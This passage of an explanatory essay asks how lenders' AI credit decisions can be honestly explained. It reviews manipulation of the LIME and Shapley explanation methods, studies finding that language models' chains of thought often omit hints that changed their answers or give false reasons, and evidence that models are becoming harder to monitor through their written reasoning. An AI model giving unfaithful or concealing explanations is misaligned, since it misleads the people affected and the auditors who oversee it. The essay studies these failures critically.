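| Applicants with two missed payments | +22 | 0 |

A lender that compares Maya with other people who have missed two payments can truthfully report that her missed payments added nothing. It could even defend this as a comparison between similar people.

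The choice of model has a similar effect. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on data about diabetes that agreed on 94% of their predictions. The explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues generated several for a typical applicant from one model, and fewer than half of the changes they described also altered a second model's prediction.

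Many of LIME's altered copies describe people who could hardly exist, so a dishonest lender could change how its model treats those copies without affecting any real applicant. Popoola and Sheppard, who reviewed more than 300 publications, report that researchers have used such tricks to hide discrimination from both LIME and Shapley values. They conclude that no method of this kind, applied from outside after the decision, can certify that a model applies the same criteria to two groups.

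Some methods are still better than others. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten of them from 1 to 5. For stability, which means giving similar cases similar explanations, LIME scored 1 and Shapley values scored 4. Shapley values also scored 5 for picking out the inputs that matter. These scores are the researchers' judgments of the literature, not new measurements. A high score doesn't solve the problem in the table, since all three rows come from a correct calculation.

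Bordt and colleagues conclude that complicated models have no single true reason for a decision. That seems right for dividing the 30 points between the two inputs, because they raise Maya's risk mostly in combination. Counterfactuals have less of this problem. There is one right answer to whether she would have got the loan without the missed payments, and anyone who can run the model can find it.

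They also argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can run the model herself. A regulator looking for discrimination could run thousands of test cases and ignore the bank's explanation. But Maya would first need to know which facts were worth testing.

### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model can make a decision and then write a fluent reason for it. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this text reveals what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

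*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to check whether models mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time. Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test.

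| Model | Tested by | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek model without reasoning training | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| All 12 models | Young | 70% |

The three results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test. Young's hints, for instance, were more explicit than Chen's, which probably made the models more likely to mention them. Models also differ a lot, so a lender can't rely on any single figure to decide how far to trust a model's reasons. By Young's main measure, the best of the 12 models mentioned the hint 90% of the time and the worst 40%.

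How often models mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 36% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. A note on Maya's file that another reviewer had already refused her might also influence the decision without being mentioned, and she would probably want to know about it.

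Applicants would normally see the model's final answer but not its reasoning. Using a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions asked the models to select an answer, so they might disclose more if asked directly for their reasons. Still, a lender that reads the reasoning but forwards only the answer could leave out what influenced the decision, which is the part Maya needs.

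Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do, but it includes an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. When the researchers changed the person from white to black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction. Because both facts changed together, the example doesn't show which one mattered, but leaving either out of a refusal letter would be a serious omission.

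A model's counterfactuals about its own decisions can also be unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to suggest either changes so large that they would obviously work or smaller ones that were misleading. Maya might be told, for example, that she would have got the loan on a salary of £200,000. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models do better, but that a prompt can make these explanations more convincing and less faithful. A lender therefore shouldn't choose its prompt by how convincing its letters sound.

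Sometimes the stated reason is false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. The profiles described films and similar subjects, not job applicants, but an applicant could easily disprove a false reason like this if the employer told her what it was.

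Tests of written reasoning may also become less useful. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better initial training and some changes in design help models solve problems without writing out the steps. Other parts of training can give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they improve. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. If a model works out a refusal without writing anything down, an auditor can examine only its stated reason and its behaviour.

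### Should AI meet a higher bar than doctors?

People also get their own reasons wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call humans "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain decisions afterwards, citing psychological research from 1977. That research was about people in general, so it doesn't show how often doctors misstate their reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI to a similar standard of explanation as humans for now, and left open whether the standard should change later.

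Equal treatment makes sense when the reasons can be judged without knowing what produced the decision. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation mostly out of habit and then gives her patient good evidence for it. He can take that evidence to another surgeon, and if it is sound, her habit matters little. Her motive would matter if it were a payment from the manufacturer. Maya's case is more like the one with the payment, because she needs to know what actually lowered her score. If she were given a sensible reason that played no part, she would try to fix the wrong thing.

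One good reason to ask more of AI than of people is that its reasons are easier to test. A lender can change one fact and rerun a model in seconds, but nobody can make a doctor forget a patient and decide again. A flaw in one system can also put the same false reason in thousands of letters. However, a stricter standard might push lenders back to loan officers whose reasons nobody can check. It therefore seems best to be strict about specific claims that a lender can easily test, without demanding a complete account of the model.

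### Simpler models, reruns and admitting doubt

The most direct solution is to use a model that people can read. Krishna and colleagues' results on the German loan data give little support to the objection that simple models are less accurate. Logistic regression, which works much like a points-based scorecard, was right for 74% of the test applicants, compared with 75% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 70% for a neural network. The test covered only 200 people, and a bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well readable models work when a company wants to mislead. Although Maya's scorecard is readable, her lender can still omit the missed payments from her explanation.

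A lender that keeps a complex model can check each letter before sending it by making the change the letter describes, running the system again and seeing whether the decision reverses. This check would have exposed the problem in the public housing example. Arunkumar V found that language models could do some of this checking, depending on what they were asked. They approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but a strong model could identify the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

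Reruns take more care when a language model makes the decision. The lender has to change facts that the explanation left out, such as race, as well as those it included. It also has to test irrelevant edits as a control, because Rastogi found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile could change a model's choice. If irrelevant edits reverse the refusal as often as changing the supposed reason does, that reason explains very little. Reruns also cover only the changes that somebody thought to try.

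The lender can also admit what it doesn't know. Samuel's doctor could tell him that she doesn't know why the software recommended surgery, and he could ask for her own judgment. The same admission would be much less useful to Maya, because the decision about her has already been made and she would have nothing to check.

But a lender usually knows more than that. With the two-input model, it could write, "Your debts and two missed payments together raised your estimated risk from 10% to 40%. We cannot say how much of the increase came from each." That is more honest than splitting the increase into 13 and 17 points, and Maya would still learn about the missed payments.
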